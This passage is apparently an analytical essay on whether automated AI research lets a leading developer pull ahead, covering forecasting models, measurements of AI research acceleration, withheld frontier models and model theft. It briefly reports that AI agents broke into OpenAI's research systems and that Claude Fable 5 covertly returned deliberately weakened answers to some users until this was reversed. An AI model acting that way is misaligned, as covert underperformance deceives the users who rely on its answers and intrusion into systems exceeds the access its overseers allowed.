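RAND had no evidence for the values of several coefficients, including β and ρ, so it chose wide ranges and drew every value in them equally often. That is a reasonable way to explore a model, but the shares of simulations, 39% to 62%, depend on where the ranges end, so they are not probabilities of the outcome.

The range for λx matters most. In this model, a positive λx makes the gap grow whatever the other coefficients are. The range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws are positive, which guarantees that the gap grows in at least 62.5% of the runs. About 78% of the runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. If the chance of a positive λx were only one in ten, about 13% of runs would be expected to reach a hundredfold gap, instead of 51%.

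The top value of 0.5 comes from a short calculation about AI speeding up AI research:

λx = θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4

The 1.4 is the current yearly growth in the logarithm of software efficiency. Sytsma assumes that automation would make this progress four times as fast (m = 4), that half of it matters for the economy's technology (s = 0.5), and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after the follower has copied what it can (θ = 0.25). The result is 0.53, which he rounds down.

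Sytsma supports the half with estimates of how much AI progress comes from algorithms, but gives no evidence for the quarter. This is a serious weakness because the dispute is about how much of a lead survives copying. If θ were 0.1, the top value would be about 0.2 and only 40% of the draws would be positive. If θ were 0.5, the top value would be above 1. The calculation also yields a fixed amount of growth per year, whereas the model multiplies λx by the size of the gap. The two agree only when the gap is 1.

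The bottom of RAND's range, −0.30, may not be low enough. At that value, a technology gap takes more than two years to halve, while in Gan's model of AI rivalry, diffusion alone would halve it in about five months. With decay that fast, a lead could grow only if the feedback between use and learning were about five times as strong as the bottom of RAND's range requires. But an economy's technology in general spreads more slowly than a training method, so the right value for RAND's purpose may lie between the two.

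The model is most useful for showing which quantities to measure. It gives little reason to think a hundredfold gap is likely. Its results concern whole economies after artificial general intelligence arrives, so they don't transfer directly to companies today.

### Does the money go to the leader?

Among companies, better models do bring in money for chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its spending on compute then rose too. But Anthropic was behind OpenAI in both compute and general capability at the time. Customers, particularly programmers, preferred its products, and the resulting revenue funded compute that helped it catch up.

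Serving more customers also takes more chips. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. According to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026), demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Popular developers may therefore have to choose between using their compute to serve users and using it to develop their next model. In the short run, this makes it harder to turn more use into better technology.

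Followers can also pay for chips with money other than AI revenue. Google and Meta have their advertising, and xAI had investors. Chinese developers are in a weaker position, since the six leading Chinese firms earn only about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If revenue does make a lead last, it will probably preserve the American lead over China before it preserves one American company's lead over another.

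### Pulling away or being leapfrogged

Economists argued about a similar question in the 1980s. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery's *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) explained why a leader might stay ahead. Suppose a monopolist earns a profit of 100 a year. If a challenger gets a new invention, competition will cut the monopolist's profit to 40 and the challenger will earn 30. The monopolist will therefore pay up to 60 a year to keep the invention from the challenger, who will pay at most 30. The monopolist can outbid the challenger because the two competitors would earn only 70 between them, less than the 100 the monopolist earns alone.

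Jennifer Reinganum (1983) reached the opposite conclusion in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*. In her model, spending more on research raises the chance of finding an invention first but doesn't guarantee it. If the invention is good enough to take over the whole market, the leader has less reason to hurry than the challenger, because the leader would be replacing a product that already makes money. The leader therefore spends less on research than the challenger, and the challenger is more likely to win.

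Gilbert and Newbery's argument applies to chips, because a company that bids enough can be sure of getting them, and the developer that earns the most from each chip can outbid the others. Anthropic's lease of Colossus fits this well. The search for new AI methods is closer to Reinganum's case, because nobody can be sure of finding them. However, the leader in her model holds back from innovating to protect an existing product, whereas leading AI developers often release models that outperform their own previous best.

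## Would automated AI research widen a lead?

Automated research could widen a lead in capability even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose the frontier advances by 15 index points a year, which is close to its recent pace, and the follower is three months behind, or 3.75 points. The leader then builds a model that makes its research five times as fast, so it gains 75 points a year. The follower reaches the same level three months later and gets the same speed-up, but by then the leader has gained another 18.75 points. The follower is still three months behind, but the gap in points has grown fivefold, to the equivalent of 15 months of progress at the old pace.

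With that difference, the leader's model could complete tasks about 13 times as long as the follower's, if five points on Epoch AI's index still meant a doubling in task length, as they did when Epoch launched it. Before the speed-up, the ratio was 1.7.

The gap in this example grows once and then stays the same, because both developers now gain 75 points a year. It would keep growing only if research kept accelerating.

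### From a fixed lag to a growing gap

Task length and effective compute tend to multiply over time, so it makes sense to compare two developers by the ratio between them. If the quantity grows at a steady rate g and the follower's lag is L, then

ratio = e^(gL)

If a leader and a follower improve at the same steady exponential rate and the follower stays a fixed number of months behind, the ratio between their capabilities stays constant, but it is larger when growth is faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the testing nonprofit METR, found that the length of software tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer with a six-month lead can handle tasks 3.2 times as long as its follower can. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months,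 the same lead gave a ratio of 1.8.

Growth can also accelerate so sharply that, on paper, it reaches infinity at a finite date T. The ratio at time t is then

ratio = ((T − t + L) / (T − t))^k

where k is a constant. As t approaches T, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and the top shrinks only to L. The ratio therefore rises without limit, although the follower is never more than L behind.

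No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula can apply only until progress reaches some limit, such as the best algorithms the available chips can run. If the lag holds, the follower reaches that limit L months after the leader. An enormous gap that opened this way would therefore last about as long as the original lag.

### When does research speed itself up?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) whether AI progress could keep accelerating through better software alone, without new chips, which they call a software intelligence explosion. Their answer depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

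Let A be the efficiency of the software and Q the total research done so far, so that A = Q^r. If AI systems do all the research, software that is twice as efficient gets twice as much research out of the same chips. Research then accumulates at the rate

dQ/dt = A = Q^r

When r is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before, and A would grow without limit as a finite date approached. In this case, k in the formula for the ratio equals r/(r − 1). When r is 1, each doubling takes the same time. When r is below 1, good ideas get harder to find faster than the AI systems get better at finding them, so each doubling takes longer than the one before.

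The table applies this to a follower three months behind. In each column, the leader's software at first doubles about every eight months, and the follower takes the same path three months later. For r = 2, the finite date is month 24.

| Months from the start | Ratio if r = 0.5 | Ratio if r = 1 | Ratio if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| 12 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.56 |
| 18 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 2.25 |
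| 21 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 4 |
| 23 | 1.09 | 1.28 | 16 |

The ratios barely change for most of the first year, so an observer would have trouble telling the three cases apart until quite late. Most of the widening in the last column comes in the final few months.

Nobody knows whether r is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data. Researchers estimate r by comparing an input, such as the number of AI researchers, with an output, such as how efficiently algorithms use training compute, and they measure both badly. Uncertainty about the output alone can move r from below 1 to above it. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from about threefold to tenfold, and using the high figure instead of the low one roughly doubles r, for example from 0.7 to almost 1.5.

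### How much faster is AI research now?

AI developers use AI in their research. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on an expert workshop about what this means. Some observers expect AI research to become fully automated, while others see a mundane extension of existing tools.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the eightfold and fourfold figures both overstate the real gain.

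Staff surveys are weak evidence, though. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. People also misjudge their own speed. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a newer survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to two times as much value.

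The tests with fixed goals are more convincing. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent a week on it and recovered 23% of the performance lost to weak supervision. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

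Choosing what to work on is harder for models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Anthropic argues that this weakness matters less than it seems, since most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a developer could get a large speed-up from models with poor judgment, although its own researchers would still have to decide what to work on.

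### From eight times the code to twice the progress

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree, worked out what eight times as much code might mean for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, their output rises by

8^0.5 = 2.8

The answer doesn't change much under different assumptions. It stays between 2.75 and 2.91 whether code is a good substitute for other research work or a rather poor one. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mostly speeds up unimportant code, and to about 2 if AI also uses nearly twice as many lines of code to do the same job. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

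But research also needs compute, and a faster researcher doesn't get more chips. Kwa uses a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

With 2.8 times the labor and no extra compute, progress is 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the speed of progress would take 3.5 times the labor. This explains how Anthropic's engineers could feel several times more productive while its models improved less than twice as fast.

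METR then estimated the pace of improvement more directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

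The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to Kwa's 1.77, which comes from different data. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

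Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because competitors could use the details to speed up their own work, so it evidently thinks followers would catch up faster if they could read the full report.

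The finding surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was less surprised and thinks the result fits what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

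Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The October report deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu's claim was a remark in an interview. The two statements could both be true if the speed-up began recently.

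AI progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures of capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, long before AI systems could do much research by themselves. Most of those measures cover programming and mathematics, so progress in other areas may not have accelerated as much.

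### Has the speed-up widened any lead?

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up since October 2025 was only 1.4 times. This could mean that Anthropic is accelerating more than its competitors. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Anthropic was also behind OpenAI for most of this period, and a developer has to improve faster than the leader to catch up.

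So far Anthropic has drawn level with OpenAI but has not pulled away. That isn't strong evidence against the theory, because the expected effect is still small. If progress became 1.9 times as fast, first for the leader and then for the follower, the gap produced by a three-month lag would grow from 3.75 points to about seven. The top models' scores have margins of error of about three points each way, so a change of that size would be hard to see.

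### Will a shortage of chips stop the acceleration?

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. A million automated researchers with only enough chips for one large experiment would spend most of their time waiting for its result. If this objection is right, automation gives the leader a limited speed-up, and the gap stops growing once the follower gets the same speed-up.

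Everything depends on how well extra labor can make up for scarce compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Greenblatt's formula assumes a σ of 1. The table keeps his weights for labor and compute but adds two more pessimistic cases, and holds compute fixed:

| Research labor | Speed if σ = 1 | Speed if σ = 0.5 | Speed if σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | no change |
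| 10 times | 3.5 times | 2.0 times | no change |
| 100 times | 12.6 times | 2.2 times | no change |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.2 times | no change |

In the middle case, even unlimited labor makes progress only 2.2 times as fast, and a three-month lag could never grow into a gap of more than about eight index points.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) replies that the strongest form of the objection has already failed. Growth in compute hasn't accelerated, so if compute alone set the pace, extra labor would have made little difference. A twofold speed-up is incompatible with the last column of the table. He adds that compute could still become a bottleneck later, which he considers the most plausible version of the objection.

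The figures so far fit either of the first two columns. A 1.7-fold speed-up from AI requires about 2.7 times the labor if σ is 1 and about four times if σ is 0.5. Kwa's central estimate of the labor gain is near 2.7, and the estimate by Anthropic's staff is almost exactly four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the staff's figure, but its writer would radically shorten their timelines if it were true. Better measurements of these researchers' productivity would therefore also help show whether the acceleration can continue.

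Even a σ of 1 makes an explosion harder. If progress depends on labor to the power 0.55 and compute is fixed, doubling software efficiency doubles the labor but speeds up research only 1.46 times. Each doubling would then take less time than the last only if r were above 1.8, instead of above 1.

A good reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If the compute needed for every experiment fell as fast as the software improved, compute would no longer be meaningfully scarce and the threshold would go back to 1. The reply fails for methods that researchers can test only in very large training runs, because the chips a developer owns limit the size of its largest run. Davidson accepts that much algorithmic progress may depend on such methods, though METR found no obvious bottleneck in the coming year, which is some evidence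 against this.

Davidson thinks METR's findings make an intelligence explosion moderately more likely, but says it "still could go either way." Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. That would turn a three-month lag into a gap of about 8 to 11 points. For a small lead to grow without limit, the most widely discussed outcome, AI research would have to be automated and r would have to be high enough to overcome whatever bottleneck compute creates.

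### How much of the leader's progress reaches the follower?

A follower that had to make every discovery itself would do badly. With half the leader's chips, it would need about twice as long to cover the same ground. If the leader took two years, the follower's lag would grow by another two. What prevents this is diffusion, and Gan builds it into a model of two rivals whose AI systems increasingly do their research for them:

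follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

The follower's own research speeds up as it gets more chips and its models improve. The second term is δ, the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

Capability runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, and at the same level of compute, research is ten times as productive at 1 as at 0. The leader takes 18 months to get from one to the other, but needs only about three months for the second half. Solving the equations with Gan's values gives this race:

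| Month | Leader's level | Follower's level | Gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 6.0 months |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 5.9 months |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 5.7 months |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 5.4 months |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 4.8 months |

The follower ends up slightly less far behind the leader in time, but 11 times as far behind in capability as it was at the start. When the leader's AI surpasses every human scientist, the follower's AI is little more than a third of the way to that level.

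At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. A follower with the same compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months, even if it learns nothing from the leader.

### Which of Gan's numbers are assumptions?

Nearly all of these numbers are judgments or assumptions. The 18 months, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the growth of compute and the tenfold rise in productivity. The diffusion rate, 10.6% of the gap a month, is the value that makes the model match the lag and the catch-up time. The 81% follows from that rate, and nobody has measured either figure.

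The share is sensitive to its inputs. In a simpler version with constant speeds and the catch-up time held at 12 months, the share is 94% for a four-month lag, 80% for a six-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

Gan's follower also seems too weak at research to represent China. At the same capability and date, its research runs at 13% of the leader's pace, which the leader could match with 1.7% of its compute. China has about a seventh of America's AI compute. Gan assumes that four times the compute doubles the pace of research, so a seventh of the compute gives about 38% of the pace. Gan doesn't run that exact case, but a follower at 27% catches up in 9.1 months and one at 42% in 7.6, so a follower at 38% would take around eight months instead of 12. This estimate is rough because a country's chips are not all available for one developer's research.

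The model is more useful for comparing ways to slow a follower. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3 months, and halving diffusion to 14.9. None of these measures comes close to doubling the time a leader could safely stop.

### Do lags stay the same length when progress speeds up?

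The opening example assumes that a three-month lag stays at three months however fast the leader goes. Gan's model can't test this because it comes close to assuming it. If the leader advances at a constant speed v and the follower's own research at a, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ, and the lag at

lag = (1 − a/v) / δ

The follower's lag can never be longer than 1/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower in the first section starts 100 units behind a leader that gains about 17 units a month. Each month, diffusion closes 13% of the gap and the follower's own research adds 3.4 units. If the leader becomes five times as fast and the follower's research doesn't speed up, the gap eventually grows to about 600 units, but the lag only rises from six months to a little over seven.

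The lag barely changes because the follower is assumed to absorb 13% of the gap every month, however large the gap is. The follower would have to go from learning 13 units a month to learning 80, which is doubtful because it takes people, chips and time to understand new methods and train a model with them. If it could absorb no more than 40 units a month, its lag would grow by about two weeks every month. The follower's capacity to absorb is also what matters most for RAND's self-reinforcement term, which depends on how much of the gap created by a speed-up remains after copying.

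The historical record gives some evidence the other way, because the gap in points stayed about the same when progress sped up. Chinese developers took 14 months to match GPT-4, when the frontier was gaining about six points a year, so the gap was about seven points. Since the first reasoning models, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year and the lags have averaged six and a half months, which makes the gap about seven and a half points.

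But the first period includes only one model. The acceleration in 2024 also came from a method that followers could use within months, whereas a leader with automated researchers gets its speed from a model that followers don't yet have, unless the leader sells them access.

The acceleration that METR dates to October 2025 is a closer match. Chinese developers took an average of 6.6 months to pass the seven leading American models released from September 2024 to October 2025, and 6.1 months to pass the three released from November 2025 to February 2026. The lag has hardly changed, as the opening example assumes. But the second average may rise, because it can include only models that a Chinese developer has already passed.

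Automated research could shorten the lag by making imitation faster. Anthropic reports that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the published papers in one test, and 15 months later they could reproduce nearly all of them. A follower with such a system can rebuild a published method much sooner than its staff could. But this helps only with methods the leader publishes. Competitors also have fewer people to hire away when research depends less on people.

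## What happens when a developer keeps its best models to itself?

Public rankings cover the models that companies have released, but the companies themselves work with newer ones. Staff often spend weeks or months using a new model to write code and run experiments before customers get it, and some models never reach customers at all. A ranking therefore shows how far apart the developers were some time ago. It gives the right lag only if every developer waits equally long before a release:

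true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose a leader releases a model, and a follower releases an equally capable one five months later. If the leader had used its model for three and a half months before releasing it, and the follower had held its own for one month, the true lag is seven and a half months. If the follower had held its model longer than the leader did, the true lag would be shorter than the public one.

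### The withheld models of 2026

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour check for behavior that might damage the company's own systems. A month later, a data leak exposed a draft announcement that described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities," according to Fortune (2026). On 7 April, Anthropic released the model to a small number of partners, for defensive work only. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them by itself, and Anthropic worried that attackers would use it too.

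The public got a comparable model on 9 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two forms of one new model, Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. They have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards.

Three days later, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. It did so to be sure of complying with a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to the company statement that Willison (2026) quotes. *Fable's Return and Fallout* dates the return of access to 1 July. During the 19 days without access, nobody could buy the model ranked first on Epoch AI's index.

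OpenAI was training models of the GPT-6 Astra class by 20 July, when it discovered that AI agents had compromised its research systems. It paused some training for two weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, which it defines as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI tightened its rules for using Astra internally and began releasing it on 3 September. Willison (2026) reports that a limited set of organizations got access first and that paying users were to follow within days.

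The wait seems to have helped OpenAI. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its coding product Codex, called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" and said the company had moved some of its plans forward by six months. His remarks, quoted by the blogger Liberty in *Living One Model Ahead* (2026), warrant some caution because he had a new product to promote, and finishing products sooner is not the same as doing research faster. Five days after Astra's release, OpenAI announced that a significantly more capable model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

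Anthropic also held back "Model 2," which it disclosed in August. Its staff used the model heavily for coding, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic rated it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's judgment that this jump was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

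By November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that anyone could safely release the strongest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates and describes the unreleased models as "far more powerful" than the public ones. Some insiders wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

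The sources are anonymous and the article gives no test scores, so "far more powerful" is hard to convert into points or months. There is some public evidence for the claim, though. Mills points to the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, which a mathematician at Anthropic proved with an unreleased version of Claude.

### How much do the rankings miss?

Only two of these cases have dates good enough to estimate a delay:

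| Model | Earliest documented date inside the company | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February (staff use) | 7 April, to selected partners | 6 weeks |
| Its public successor, Claude Fable 5 | 24 February (staff use of Mythos Preview) | 9 June, to everyone | 15 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 July (training) or 7 August (new rules for internal use) | 3 September, to selected organizations | 4 to 6 weeks, possibly more |

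A reasonable estimate is that the first outsiders get a model after about six weeks and the public gets something as good after up to three and a half months. Both companies held these models back because of the models' hacking ability, so the delay for an ordinary model may be shorter. Delays can also be longer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, and Model 2 may never come out.

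At 14 index points a year, six weeks of progress is 1.6 points and 15 weeks is four. A hidden gap of that size is small compared with the Chinese lag, but larger than most recent gaps between Anthropic and OpenAI. The median model also stays in first place for only about seven weeks, and its developer may well be using the next one by the time it tops the index.

Last spring's ranking is probably misleading for this reason. In late April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 5.8 points higher than Anthropic's best public model. But Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for two months by then, and the later Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking and autonomous work. Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, so the two companies were probably close to level in April. Anthropic may have been ahead in March. OpenAI presumably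 had unreleased models too, so outsiders can't tell which company was ahead.

### Can a follower build on the leader's model?

The economist Parker Whitfill has questioned whether self-improving AI would protect a lead. Suppose GPT-6 helps OpenAI build GPT-7, which helps it build GPT-8. Once OpenAI releases GPT-8, a follower can use it to build GPT-9. The follower would then have the best model in the world without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

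Followers already use the leaders' models. Meta reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude, as Liberty notes, and by September Meta ranked third on one index. Some of that money presumably pays for ordinary software work, but a company that builds AI with Claude's help benefits from research that Anthropic paid for.

I don't think the follower would usually end up ahead, though, because OpenAI has GPT-8 first and can start on GPT-9 before anyone else. The follower also needs enough chips to train GPT-9, and renting GPT-8 doesn't give it OpenAI's training data or unpublished methods.

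A weaker version of the objection is much harder to answer. If a released model can do most of the research, and the follower has enough chips, the follower can repeat each of the leader's steps as soon as it gets the same model. However fast self-improvement was, the follower's lag would be roughly as long as the leader kept the model to itself, which would be six to 15 weeks for the models in the table.

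So the leader has to hold something back. It can refuse to release GPT-8, or sell a weaker general model, a strong model limited to a narrow field, or products that GPT-8 has made. Whitfill doubted that a developer could legally or technically stop competitors from using a released model for AI research, though Anthropic has since tried both legal and technical means.

Anthropic's terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Fable 5 also had a filter for requests about advanced AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. At first, Fable gave deliberately weakened answers to these requests without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested, Anthropic apologized, and by 11 June it had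 changed the filter to pass such requests openly to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Anthropic said the filter was meant to avoid speeding up developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its own top model for this research, so the filter would increase the imbalance of power. His objection holds even if Anthropic's motive is sincere.

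The filter probably doesn't protect Anthropic's lead much. It covers a few specialized subjects, and a competitor's engineers can still use Fable for most of their programming. More than 95% of Fable sessions triggered none of the filters that switch users to Opus, according to early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. A wider filter would hold competitors back more, but it would also block more harmless requests from paying customers.

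A leader can also ration how much each customer uses, which could matter a lot because AI research takes a great many agents. OpenAI used about 10,000 at once on the Navier-Stokes problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. If a follower's 1,000 researchers each used $600 worth every working day, it would pay about $150 million a year. Meta could easily afford that, so a strict quota might keep out a rich competitor when high prices alone won't.

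### What does withholding cost?

A developer that withholds its best model gives up sales revenue that could help pay for chips. The pressure to release was particularly strong in September, when OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing what could be record share offerings, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If a competitor releases an equally good model first, the developer may also permanently lose customers.

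The developer also gets less feedback. Customers complained that the first Fable and Mythos models cost too much and refused too many legitimate requests, and Anthropic addressed both problems in its September updates. Its own staff might have taken much longer to notice them. A restricted release keeps some of the benefits of outside use. Partners used Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before the public had a comparable model. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos.

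But withholding a model also frees the chips that would have served it to customers. When demand exceeds supply, as it does now, a developer can use those chips for research. This is one reason to doubt that safety explains every delay. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions other possible explanations, including that the companies are short of compute or want to cut spending before they go public. The doubt is fair, but OpenAI's delays also slowed its research, and a company that only wanted spare chips would have had no reason to accept that.

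OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security rules. Monitoring alone uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said it didn't need to pause as long as it followed its own safeguards.

Despite these delays, OpenAI still led in September, when Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI could also use the idle chips to train other models. In the week after it restricted Astra internally, the compute for training Astra-class models fell by 59%, but an increase in training of other models offset about 85% of that drop.

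### What could a thief take?

Withholding a model doesn't help if someone steals its weights. The thief could run the model without paying, remove its safeguards with further training, copy its answers without limit, and use it in their own research. Whitfill's objection would then apply even to models the leader never released.

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't get the training code, the data or the plans for the next model. The thief also needs chips to run the model. China has about a seventh of America's AI compute, so it could run far fewer copies than American companies can. The number of copies matters when thousands of agents work on one problem.

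In the simple version of Gan's model, a theft closes the gap completely, but the gap then reopens because the leader is still improving faster:

gap after t months = usual gap × (1 − e^(−δt))

If diffusion closes 13% of the gap each month (δ = 0.13), half the usual gap returns about five months after the theft. This estimate leaves out any help the thief's researchers get from using the stolen model, so the benefit could last longer.

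The faster the leader progresses, the more a follower gains by stealing its current model, but the sooner that model falls behind. A follower three months behind would gain 3.75 index points at roughly the recent pace, and 18.75 points if the leader became five times as fast. But at the faster pace, the stolen model would fall 3.75 points behind the frontier in 18 days instead of three months. The thief would have to keep stealing, unless the model was so good at research that the thief could keep up by using it.

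Unpublished methods are easier to steal than weights, because an employee can remember them. They improve the thief's next model as well as its current one. A thief that learns methods three times as efficient as its own gains about four months, the same as it would from tripling its compute. Methods also go out of date, but a good one can stay useful through several generations of models.

In June, Anthropic wrote that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of getting at Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It didn't think such states were prioritizing this. In an earlier risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted errors in its security and other processes, and said that this standard of rigor would not be enough for more capable models.

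A security breach could end a developer's private lead overnight, and outsiders might not hear about it for months. Developers have to protect their models from other AI systems as well as from spies. OpenAI began encrypting the saved copies of Astra and restricting who can use them after AI agents broke into its research systems, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### Does withholding hide gaps or create them?

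It does both, but so far it has mostly hidden them. A private model creates a gap only if it makes its developer's research faster than the research of competitors, who have to use older or weaker models:

extra lead = (leader's speed − follower's speed) × months of exclusive use

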